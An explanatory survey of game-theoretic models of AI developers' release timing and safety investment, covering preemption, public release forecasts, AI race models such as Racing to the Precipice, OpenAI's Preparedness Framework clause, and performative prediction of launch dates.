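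Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies preemption to AI developers. The paper is a preprint that Qi calls preliminary and incomplete. In its main model, two equally capable developers start work at the same time. Their models get better and safer with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to launch gets a fixed share of the market above one half, and if both launch together, each gets half. Profits are worth less the later they come. The harm a poor model does to the public doesn't affect the developers' profits.

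In Qi's numerical example, the first developer to launch gets 70% of the market. A developer without a rival would launch at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, when its model had reached 91% of the best possible quality. A planner who also counted harm to the public would wait until 2.64. With two developers, each plans to launch just before the other until the launch date falls to 0.38, when quality is 32%.

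Even a small advantage for the first developer to launch makes the release date much earlier. If the split is 55% to 45%, the same equation gives a date of about 1.05, still less than half of 2.40. This happens because quality improves slowly near the end, so a developer loses little by launching slightly earlier but gains a whole block of customers. If those customers arrived gradually, or many were happy to switch later, developers would have less reason to launch before each other.

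Under Qi's payoffs, A's best launch date moves earlier as a reliable forecast puts B's launch earlier, but past a certain point it jumps much later. If B will launch between 0.38 and 2.40, A should launch just before B. If B will launch before 0.38, A would have to release a very poor model to beat it, so A does better to accept second place and wait until 2.40.

The payoffs in Qi's model suggest that one developer will launch at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, although Qi's account of the equilibrium has both launching at 0.38. On a scale where perfect quality and the whole market would be worth 1, a developer that launches at 0.38 together with its rival earns about 0.15. It could earn about 0.21 by letting the rival launch alone and following at 2.40, so launching together is not a best response. One of Qi's own lemmas also rules out joint launches before the date a lone developer would choose.

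This matters for the preprint's main prediction, that rivals' launches will cluster. Qi cites four frontier models released in November 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 12 November, xAI's Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. These releases spanned 12 days, not six as Qi says. Qi doesn't test whether they were closer together than chance would produce. If the payoffs lead to one early launch and one late one, even a real cluster would be evidence against the model.

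Qi also predicts that developers will launch earlier in markets where switching is hard for customers, such as business software, than where it is easy, such as consumer chatbots. This prediction would make a better test, but nobody seems to have checked it.

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period would make AI models worse. If a developer had to announce that its model was finished, stop improving it, and wait a fixed time before release, Qi argues, it would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait. It would still launch at 0.38, but with a less developed model. With a wait of 0.19, quality would fall from 32% to 17%.

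This doesn't follow from the algebra. The wait delays the leader's and the follower's profits equally, so it reduces both by the same percentage and leaves the comparison between them unchanged. Developers would still finish at 0.38, with quality at 32%, but would launch at 0.57. Qi also says that quality would improve if developers could keep working during the wait, but this is true only if the wait is longer than 0.38, which would force a later first launch with a better model. With a wait of 0.19, developers would announce at 0.19 and the first launch would still come at 0.38, with quality at 32%.

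A compulsory wait between announcement and launch would also give everyone an unusually good release forecast, because an announcement would reveal the earliest possible launch date. In Qi's model, though, a rival couldn't use this information to overtake the announcing developer, since it would have to wait just as long after its own announcement.

Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of causing a catastrophe by launching too early may not be enough to make developers wait. If a catastrophe would hurt both developers regardless of which one caused it, the harm lowers the payoffs from leading and following equally. It therefore doesn't affect the choice between them, and developers may launch even though they expect to lose by it. In Tan's model, this happens in a wider range of cases as the catastrophe gets worse. The argument relies on each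 developer believing that the other will launch anyway, so a credible forecast that the rival will wait could change a developer's decision.

### Why a public forecast can get too much weight

A developer has to decide how much weight to give published forecasts and its own private information. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows that people who want to act alike give extra weight to information they all share, even if they are rational and know that it is no more accurate than their own.

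Suppose the best week to launch the next generation of AI models depends on things like the supply of chips, and no developer knows exactly when it is. A published release forecast gives every developer the same clue, and each developer also has a private clue from its staff. Let a be the precision of the public clue and b the precision of the private one, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. A developer that only wanted to find the best week would give the forecast a weight of a/(a + b).

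Now suppose developers also want to launch close to one another. Let c, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much they care about this compared with finding the best week. Morris and Shin's equilibrium gives the forecast a weight of

a / (a + b(1 − c))

If the two clues are equally precise and c is 0.5, the weight is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Without the wish to match others, it would be one half. The slope k/(1 + k) in the release-date formula is similar to c, because it is the weight that A gives to its rival's date. With k = 1, the slope is also 0.5.

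The forecast gets extra weight because it is the only thing each developer is sure the other has seen. Suppose the forecast is week 12 and A's private clue points to week 24. Since both are equally precise, A's best estimate is week 18. A doesn't know B's private clue, but its best guess is that this clue also points to week 18. B will average its clue with the forecast, so A expects B's estimate to be week 15. A also expects B to think that A's estimate is week 13.5. Each further step of guessing what the other thinks brings the answer closer to week 12. Combining all these steps gives a launch in week 16 instead of week 18.

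Developers that care a lot about matching each other can end up following even a poor forecast:

| Wish to match others (c) | Weight if the forecast is as precise as private information | Weight if it is a quarter as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 71% |

Any error in the forecast gets the same extra weight. With equal precisions and c = 0.5, a forecast that is three weeks too early makes every developer launch two weeks earlier, instead of one and a half. Because all developers share this error, it doesn't cancel out across them as private errors tend to.

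Morris and Shin find that developers rely more on their private information if they instead want to avoid each other, as in the crowded-week example. If the wish to be different is as strong as the wish to match was before, the weight on a forecast as precise as their private information falls to 40%. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, reach the same conclusion about matching for a wider class of models, and add that the stronger reaction to public information makes the overall outcome more volatile.

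Morris and Shin also concluded, more controversially, that more precise public information can leave people worse off. They measured welfare by how close everyone's choices come to the best one, and left out the gains from matching other people's choices because one person's gain there is another's loss. Under this measure, a more precise forecast can do harm by drawing people away from good private information.

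Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model but showed that more precise public information seldom lowers welfare. It does so only if a/b is less than (2c − 1)(1 − c), which requires c to be greater than 0.5. Because (2c − 1)(1 − c) is never more than one eighth, the public information must also be less than an eighth as precise as the private information. In the example with c = 0.5, developers give the forecast too much weight, but improving it still helps them. Svensson also showed that if public and private information are equally precise, having the public information is always better than having none.

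Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions in a reply under the same title. But they pointed out that when people care a great deal about matching, public information has to be fairly precise to be better than none. Its precision must be more than 2c − 1 times that of the private information, which is more than 90% when c = 0.95.

Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank's information would be less than an eighth as precise as a private firm's, since central banks spend far more on collecting data. Release forecasts have no such advantage over a developer's staff. An eighth of the precision means errors about 2.8 times as large, so if staff are typically wrong by three weeks, a forecast would fall below that threshold if it were typically wrong by more than about eight and a half weeks. Metaculus's combined estimate of GPT-6's release date, as of autumn 2025, was wrong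 by about six months. Rival developers' staff may not have done much better that far ahead, but they probably had a much clearer idea by the week before the launch.

Morris and colleagues raised another difficulty, which may matter more for release forecasts. Svensson's result assumes that the errors in public and private information are unrelated. In their example, a central bank has two sources, one of which shares an error with people's private information. Using both sources makes the bank's estimate twice as precise as using only the other one. Yet if c is 0.5, using both moves people's choices further from the truth, raising their average squared error from 0.35 to 0.39.

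The result depends on how strongly the shared error affects the bank's source. Svensson preferred a version in which it has half the effect. The average squared error then falls to 0.20, so using both sources is clearly better. For AI launches, the shared error could come from an incorrect leak on X. If both the traders who set a market price and the staff of rival developers have read the leak, the staff may take the price as independent confirmation of what they already believed.

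## What developers do with safety testing when they learn a rival's position

A developer that fears a rival's launch can change its own release date, but it can also finish sooner by testing its model less or releasing it with weaker protection against misuse. In the release-date formula, poor preparation hurt only the developer that launched early. Several models of AI races assume instead that a badly tested AI could harm everyone. They calculate how much safety a developer gives up once it knows how close its rivals are.

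### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

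A team's payoff is 1 if it wins with a safe AI, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A higher µ means skill matters more compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which can easily outweigh a difference in skill if µ is 0.5 but often can't if µ is 4.

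Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's. They argue that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the first case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build the AI.

With two teams, the equilibrium safety levels are as follows, with a maximum of 1:

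- If teams know nobody's capability, both choose s = µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e).
- If both know both capabilities, the winner chooses s = ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead in capability.

The last formula comes from the laggard's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard must reduce its own safety to just below s − ∆. Winning this way is worth about s − ∆ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = ∆/e, and above that level the laggard would overtake.

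Suppose µ is 2 and e is 1. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose complete safety. Now suppose their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.5. If each team knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% risk of disaster. If each also knows its rival's, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.1 and lowers its safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. But if the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the stronger team could see that its lead was large enough to choose complete safety and still win. Learning the rival's position would then reduce the risk from 20% to zero.

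The formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities that two teams might have:

| Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, safety is highest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to cut corners, because it might give up safety when it was going to win anyway. Once it knows its own capability, it takes more risks if it is weak. Once it also knows its rival's capability, it takes risks even when it is strong, if the rival is close.

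This is also why the last two columns differ so much when skill is important. If teams know only their own capabilities, a careless winner is possible only when both teams are weak. Once they also know each other's, it is possible whenever their capabilities are close, which happens more often. Doubling µ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk by three quarters in the first case, but by less than half in the second.

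In the bottom row, learning the rival's position makes the race safer. With hostility at 0.5, this holds when µ is below about 1.7. A laggard that doesn't much mind losing has little reason to take risks once it knows it is behind, so the leader can be more careful.

The number of teams also affects the risk. With five teams and the same e and µ as in the top row, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%. The race is then so dangerous that learning the rivals' positions makes almost no difference to the risk.

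### When the stronger team can lose

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If one of two teams leads by d in score, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

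Teams that learn a rival's position compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their numerical example, where µ is 1.44 and hostility is 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer if decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous above 6. Luck makes the most difference to teams that know they are almost level, because they have much less reason to cut safety slightly if doing so no longer guarantees victory.

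In this example, public information may not add much danger when m is above 6. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose formulas give a risk of 49.5% whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. With other numbers, the difference in risk can be larger, such as the nine percentage points in the top row of the table.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev's exaggeration made the Americans race harder, though he may have hoped that it would make them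 give up.

The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, was a real achievement that everyone could see. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the launch, the United States treated the programme as urgent and put a satellite into orbit in January 1958.

Both cases show a government speeding up after it came to believe that a rival was ahead. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build missiles faster without taking less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

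Models differ on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, countries can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their summary of this work. A capable laggard may cut corners because it has no other way to win. News that it has nearly caught up could make such a laggard more careful.

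The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter also fits AI companies poorly, because the company that comes second usually releases its model too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. With hostility at 0.9, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability then choose a safety level up to 45% lower, because each team's precautions still slow it down just as much but prevent only half as much of the risk.

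### Skipping tests for fear of missing out

Choi and colleagues define a race to the bottom as a case in which both firms launch without testing, even though they would earn more in total if neither did. In the earlier example with perfectly reliable tests, both firms test first if a firm that launches early keeps less than about 64% of the market, and both launch at once if it keeps more than about 78%. Between those shares, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a forecast can start the race. They describe such a race as driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

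Firms are more likely to race when their AIs are more similar. The early firm's larger market share matters only if both AIs are safe, which is more likely when their faults are similar. If their faults were unrelated, a firm would always launch immediately only if it could keep more than 81% of the market, whereas 75% would be enough if their faults were identical.

Less reliable tests can reverse the reaction. Suppose the AIs have exactly the same faults, each has a 23% chance of being unsafe, and testing finds a fault only 75% of the time. A firm that launches early keeps 70% of the market, and the other numbers stay the same. A firm should then launch if it expects its rival to wait, but wait and learn from the rival's experience if it expects its rival to launch. These numbers are close to those in the first example, but a forecast of the rival's launch now leads to more testing rather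 than less.

### Committing to caution

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

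If there are enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Tan makes a similar argument.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes do better by committing to caution. If its promise is credible, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. A forecast that a rival will be slower and more careful would then make a developer more careful as well.

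In Armstrong and colleagues' simpler model, a binding promise of complete safety by the leader can benefit both teams. Suppose hostility is 0.5 and both teams know that one has a lead of 0.1. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader instead commits to complete safety, the laggard can win with a safety level just below 0.9 and has no reason to take more risk than that, so the risk of disaster falls to about 10%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45 even though it loses the race, and the laggard's rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

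The promise has to be binding, because once the laggard had slowed down, the leader could still win by cutting its precautions very slightly. If the laggard expected this, it would cut its own precautions too, and the promise would change nothing. The leader must also place some value on a rival's victory. At maximum hostility it places none, so it gains nothing from making the promise.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a different commitment, in which firms promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a firm, because it also values some of what the winner gives away. If firms pledge half of such profits and regard a donation as 20% as bad as a disaster, the average risk in the top row of the table when both teams know both capabilities would fall from 42% to 25%. Bova and colleagues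 find that firms rarely want to abandon the pledge after learning each other's positions, which suggests that an accurate forecast wouldn't usually undermine it.

### What a release forecast adds

Developers know more about their own capabilities than about their rivals'. A release forecast therefore moves them from each knowing only its own capability towards all knowing one another's. In the table, the full move raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the top row and lowers it from 78% to 67% in the bottom row. A forecast that is inaccurate, or that repeats what a developer's staff already know, provides only some of this knowledge or none.

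In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the order in which teams finish depends on capability minus safety, so even when a rival's early release date is accurate, the rival could be either very capable or careless. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to let the rival win. With hostility at 0.5, losing to a rival with a safety level of 0.9 is worth 0.45, but losing to one with a safety level of 0.2 is worth only 0.1. A developer therefore has more reason to race if it learns that a rival has skipped its tests than if it learns that the rival has a good model.

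Wrong forecasts can be dangerous in this model, especially if they make a rival look closer than it is. Suppose hostility is 1 and developer A leads by 0.6. If A knew its lead, it would choose a safety level of 0.6. If a forecast convinced A that its lead was only 0.1, it would choose 0.1, and the risk would rise from 40% to 90%.

A race can become safer when the leader overestimates its lead. Suppose developer A leads by only 0.1 but thinks it is far ahead and takes every precaution. If developer B knows the true gap, it can overtake A with a safety level just below 0.9. The risk is then about 10%, compared with 90% if both had known the gap. A loses the race, but it would have had only a 10% chance of succeeding anyway.

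Nobody has measured hostility, decisiveness or the importance of skill among real AI developers. Ordinary launches probably aren't very decisive, since developers release new models every few months and Cohen and colleagues found little evidence that launches take users from rivals. If so, better information about rivals is more likely to make these launches safer. A race to a system that both sides expected to bring lasting dominance would be far more decisive, and an accurate forecast that the two sides were level could do much more harm.

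### Safety policies that depend on rivals

At least one developer, OpenAI, has published a rule that lets its safeguards depend on what its competitors release. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers AI that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, and during development if the capability is "Critical". An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

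When it announced that version, OpenAI said that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do four things first or at the same time:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
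- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

The argument for such a clause is that safeguards do less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model already explains how to carry out an attack, a refusal by OpenAI's model may not stop the attacker. This argument is weaker for accidents, because a second poorly protected model can go wrong in ways the first does not, so it may add to the risk.

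Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. *Racing to the Precipice* gives one reason for concern, since each team in its model also lowers its precautions in response to the others. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival, but this would not be a high standard if the rival had almost no safeguards. If several developers had similar clauses, a single careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards.

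Other critics doubted that the framework constrained OpenAI much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis, concluded that the new version "isn’t much of a commitment". On this view, the clause matters less because OpenAI already had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as adequate protection.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. It also said that OpenAI would continue to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, so the exact terms of the clause may change. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used the clause. If it has, there should be a public notice, because OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment.

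As written in 2025, the clause applies only when a rival "releases" a system. A 90% market forecast that a rival will launch a poorly protected model next month would not satisfy it, and neither would a leak. OpenAI could still use the forecast to begin assessing the rival's model and its own safeguards, so it could act soon after the launch. But from a release date alone, OpenAI would learn little about how well the rival has protected its model, which matters most under the clause.

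## How published forecasts and release dates adjust to each other

The examples so far end when a developer reacts to a forecast. In practice, the forecaster may learn of the reaction and revise the forecast, and developers may then react again. To work out where this leads, it helps to know first whether a forecaster who foresaw the reactions could publish a forecast that came true.

### Whether a published forecast can be right

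*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasting was impossible. He thought that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. If the forecaster allowed for the reaction, people would react to the new forecast instead, and so on without end. Researchers now call a forecast performative if publishing it makes the predicted event more or less likely.

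Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied forecasts of prices. Herbert Simon's paper studied forecasts of elections, where voters may switch to the expected winner or to the expected loser. Both papers concluded that a public forecast can be right even though people react to it, provided the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast.

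Let F be the published chance that a developer will release a model this month, and let the reaction function R(F) be the true chance once everyone has read the forecast. The forecast is right if F = R(F), which makes F a fixed point. The true chance can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So as F rises from 0% to 100%, the true chance starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. Unless the true chance jumps along the way, it must equal the forecast at some point.

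The same reasoning works for dates. Take two identical developers that follow the release-date formula from earlier, with r = 20, k = 1 and m = 2. If both treat a published date F as the date of their rival's launch, both launch in week

9 + F/2

Suppose that, without a published forecast, two developers would each expect the other to launch in week 22, and both would therefore launch in week 20. A private forecast of week 20 would be correct, but publishing it would make it wrong, because both developers would then launch in week 19. Week 18 is the only date that would be correct if published, since both developers would respond by launching that week.

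Even if developers' reactions are continuous, a correct published forecast is guaranteed only if the possible release dates have limits. If developers always launched one week before the published date, no date would be right, however early. Real developers can't launch before they have a model, so a forecast of the earliest possible date would be right.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved a correct forecast exists but didn't explain how to find it. To find it, the forecaster needs to know the whole reaction function. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this includes how much people believe the forecast, since each degree of belief has its own correct forecast.

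In the example, suppose each developer gives the published date a weight of one quarter and its earlier expectation of week 22 a weight of three quarters. Both then launch in week 17.25 + F/8, and the correct forecast is about week 19.7 instead of 18. This forecast is right even though each developer expected its rival to launch in week 21.4. If the developers learn from this to trust the forecaster completely, the correct forecast for an otherwise identical launch becomes week 18, so the forecaster has to recalculate as their trust grows.

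A forecast can also strongly influence the outcome without being right. If the forecaster publishes week 12 and the developers fully believe it, both move their releases from week 20 to week 15. The forecast is self-fulfilling in the sense that publishing it moves the outcome towards the forecast date, but it is still three weeks off. A self-defeating forecast moves the outcome away from the forecast date.

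Other researchers use these words more strictly. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast self-fulfilling only if it is a fixed point. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) define a self-defeating forecast as one that causes itself to be wrong, which would include the forecast of week 12.

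### Several correct forecasts, or none

The example has only one correct date because the slope of the reaction function is one half. When the forecast moves by a week, the outcome moves by only half a week, so the two can be equal only once. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the same is true if every change in the forecast moves the outcome by a smaller amount, in either direction.

If the reaction to a forecast is stronger, more than one forecast can be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run, and readers who use this forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the reaction function they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published.

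AI launches can have the same property. In the earlier example based on Choi and colleagues' model, where an early firm keeps 70% of the market, each firm should launch without testing if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to do so. If both firms believe a published forecast of that chance, both will launch when it is above 56% and wait when it is below. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would therefore both prove correct. A forecast of 60% would lead to the launches it predicts, but it would be much too low because both launches would then be certain.

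Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone does what they expect others to do, a forecaster needs only full credibility to publish a correct forecast, and does not have to be able to work out what would have happened without it. When enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, credibility matters less, and the difficulty is working out what would happen. The model assumes a very large number of people, none of whom can individually affect the total, so it is only a rough guide to a contest between two or three companies.

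There may also be no published forecast that would be correct. Suppose officials delay a release whenever a published forecast puts the chance of release by the deadline above 50%, and the delay cuts the true chance from 80% to 20%. Any published forecast above 50% is then too high, and any at or below 50% is too low. The forecaster could correctly predict 80% in private, but publishing that forecast would trigger the delay and make it wrong.

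This doesn't contradict the 1954 result, because the true chance jumps from 80% to 20% when the forecast passes 50%. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar case in which a forecast that puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50% leads policymakers to introduce social distancing, which then prevents the cases.

Critics of Simon's proof objected that it relies on continuity. In a letter to Times Higher Education, the cosmologist John Barrow argued that the fixed-point theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. The objection hardly matters in an election with millions of voters, because one vote changes a candidate's share so little that a forecast could be almost exactly right. It matters more when a single decision by one group of officials changes the chance by 60 percentage points.

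Even then, a correct forecast may exist if the forecaster is unsure how the officials will react. Suppose their threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. As the forecast rises over this range, the chance of release falls steadily from 80% to 20%, and a forecast of 50% is correct. But it is correct only given what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew the threshold was 55% would know that the chance of release was 80% after a forecast of 50%.

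*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a critique of Simon's paper, argues that his proof doesn't really rest on mathematics. That seems fair, because the theorem applies only if people's reactions are continuous, and mathematics can't establish whether they are. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasts are based on a very narrow class of data. Release forecasts draw on leaks, announcements and past schedules, so they could have a similar problem, but Jordan studied general markets under uncertainty, not product launches.

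Sometimes a more detailed forecast solves the problem. In the earlier example, two developers would each like to launch in week 20 but want to stay at least three weeks apart. If a forecaster publishes one date for both, the forecast can't be right, because each developer will expect the other to launch then and will move at least three weeks away. Both would respond to a forecast of week 19 by launching in week 22, and to a forecast of week 22 by launching in week 19. But if the forecaster publishes week 18.5 for developer A and week 21.5 for developer B, each does best to launch on its own forecast date.

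Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. In the earlier example, the forecaster could say that the chance of release is 20% if the officials delay it and 80% if they don't. Both figures are correct whatever the officials decide after reading them. The method works if the forecast affects the release only through the officials' decision. If a rival also reads the forecast and rushes out its own model, and the developer reacts, the two figures may be wrong as well.

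### Forecasts that follow developers' plans

Most forecasters don't know the reaction function, but they can watch what developers seem to be planning and revise their forecasts to match. Such forecasts can be called tracking forecasts, though this is not an established term.

In the example with k = 1, suppose the forecaster first publishes a forecast of week 20. Both developers plan for week 19, the forecaster learns of this and publishes week 19, and both then plan for week 18.5. The forecasts run 20, 19, 18.5, 18.25 and so on, with the distance to week 18 halving each time.

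If competition matters four times as much as preparation (k = 4), the developers launch in week 2.4 + 0.8F. Successive forecasts are then weeks 20, 18.4, 17.1 and 16.1, approaching week 12. Each revision moves the date earlier and is 80% as large as the one before. The forecaster may think developers keep announcing faster progress, when they are actually reacting to the forecasts.

The first forecast in this series is only 1.6 weeks off the planned date but 8 weeks off the correct forecast. So when the slope is close to 1, a small error is poor evidence that a forecast is nearly correct.

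A string of revisions in one direction doesn't prove such reactions either, because it can also appear when forecasters are slow to accept that progress is faster than they thought. Metaculus's estimate for GPT-6, which turned out to be too late, could have moved steadily earlier for that reason alone. In a prediction market, traders who noticed the pattern could also profit by betting on earlier dates, which would push the price towards week 12 sooner than gradual revisions would.

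Developers may also launch before a tracking forecast can be revised again. Suppose k is 4 and the forecaster publishes a forecast of week 20 at the start, then revises it every four weeks. After the revision in week 12, both developers plan to launch in week 15.3, and they launch then because the next revision isn't until week 16. If the forecaster instead revises every week, they launch in week 12.4. In this model, more frequent revisions leave the developers almost three fewer weeks to prepare. This assumes that they can change their plans until the last moment, which real developers probably can't.

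The forecasts may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 18 − 1.5(F − 18), where F is the forecast week, so a forecast one week later makes the outcome a week and a half earlier. A forecast of week 18 would still be correct, but a forecaster who starts at 20 and updates to match each outcome would publish 20, 15, 22.5 and then 11.25, moving further from 18 each time.

A more cautious forecaster would do better here. If the forecaster moves only 40% of the way towards the latest plan, the first revision lowers the forecast from 20 to 18, because 40% of the five-week gap is two weeks. The forecast is then correct and needs no further revision.

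To see why, let s be the slope of the reaction function and g the distance between the forecast and the fixed point. The outcome is then a distance s × g from the fixed point. If the forecaster moves a share q of the way from the forecast to the outcome, the new distance is

(1 − q(1 − s)) × g

The forecasts settle if the number multiplying g is between −1 and 1. When the forecaster moves all the way (q = 1), this number equals the slope, s, so s must be between −1 and 1. When the forecaster moves only part of the way, s must be less than 1 and q must be less than 2/(1 − s). The table applies this to several slopes. Each series starts two weeks from the fixed point, except the one with slope 0.8, which starts eight weeks from it.

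| Slope | Fixed point | Forecasts if the forecaster moves all the way | Share of the gap that lets forecasts settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 20, 19, 18.5, 18.25 | Any |
| 0.8 | 12 | 20, 18.4, 17.1, 16.1 | Any |
| −0.5 | 18 | 20, 17, 18.5, 17.75 | Any |
| −1.5 | 18 | 20, 15, 22.5, 11.25 | Less than 80% |
| 1.2 | 18 | 20, 20.4, 20.9, 21.5 | None |

Making smaller revisions to the forecast can't help in the last row, because each time the forecast moves, the outcome moves further in the same direction. The forecast still drifts away, only more slowly.

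When the reaction function is curved, the slope near a fixed point determines whether nearby forecasts will settle there. In the bank-run example, the slopes at the fixed points of 10%, 60% and 90% are about 0.4, 1.2 and 0.6. All three forecasts are correct, but the 60% forecast is unlikely to last because the slope there is above 1. If a newspaper kept updating its forecast to match the outcome, the forecast would drift from 55% down to 10%, or from 65% up to 90%.

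For the officials with an uncertain threshold, each one-point rise in the published forecast near the correct value of 50% lowers the actual probability by three points, a slope of −3. A forecaster who started at 52% and each time moved all the way to the probability that the last forecast produced would publish 52%, 44%, 68%, 20%, 80%, and then alternate between 20% and 80%. A forecaster who moved only a quarter of the way would reach 50% in one step.

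### Performative stability and learning in games

Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem with models that people use to make decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. If the bank charges people higher interest because it considers them risky, they become more likely to default. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, which changes its lending, and that changes the data again.

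Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would leave it unchanged. A correct release forecast is the simplest example, with a single number in place of a model. A different model might still have a smaller error than a stable one, since its use might lead people to behave more predictably.

Their main theorem says that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable point if

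ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can change when the model changes by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a higher γ means the loss rises faster as the model moves away from the best one. β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

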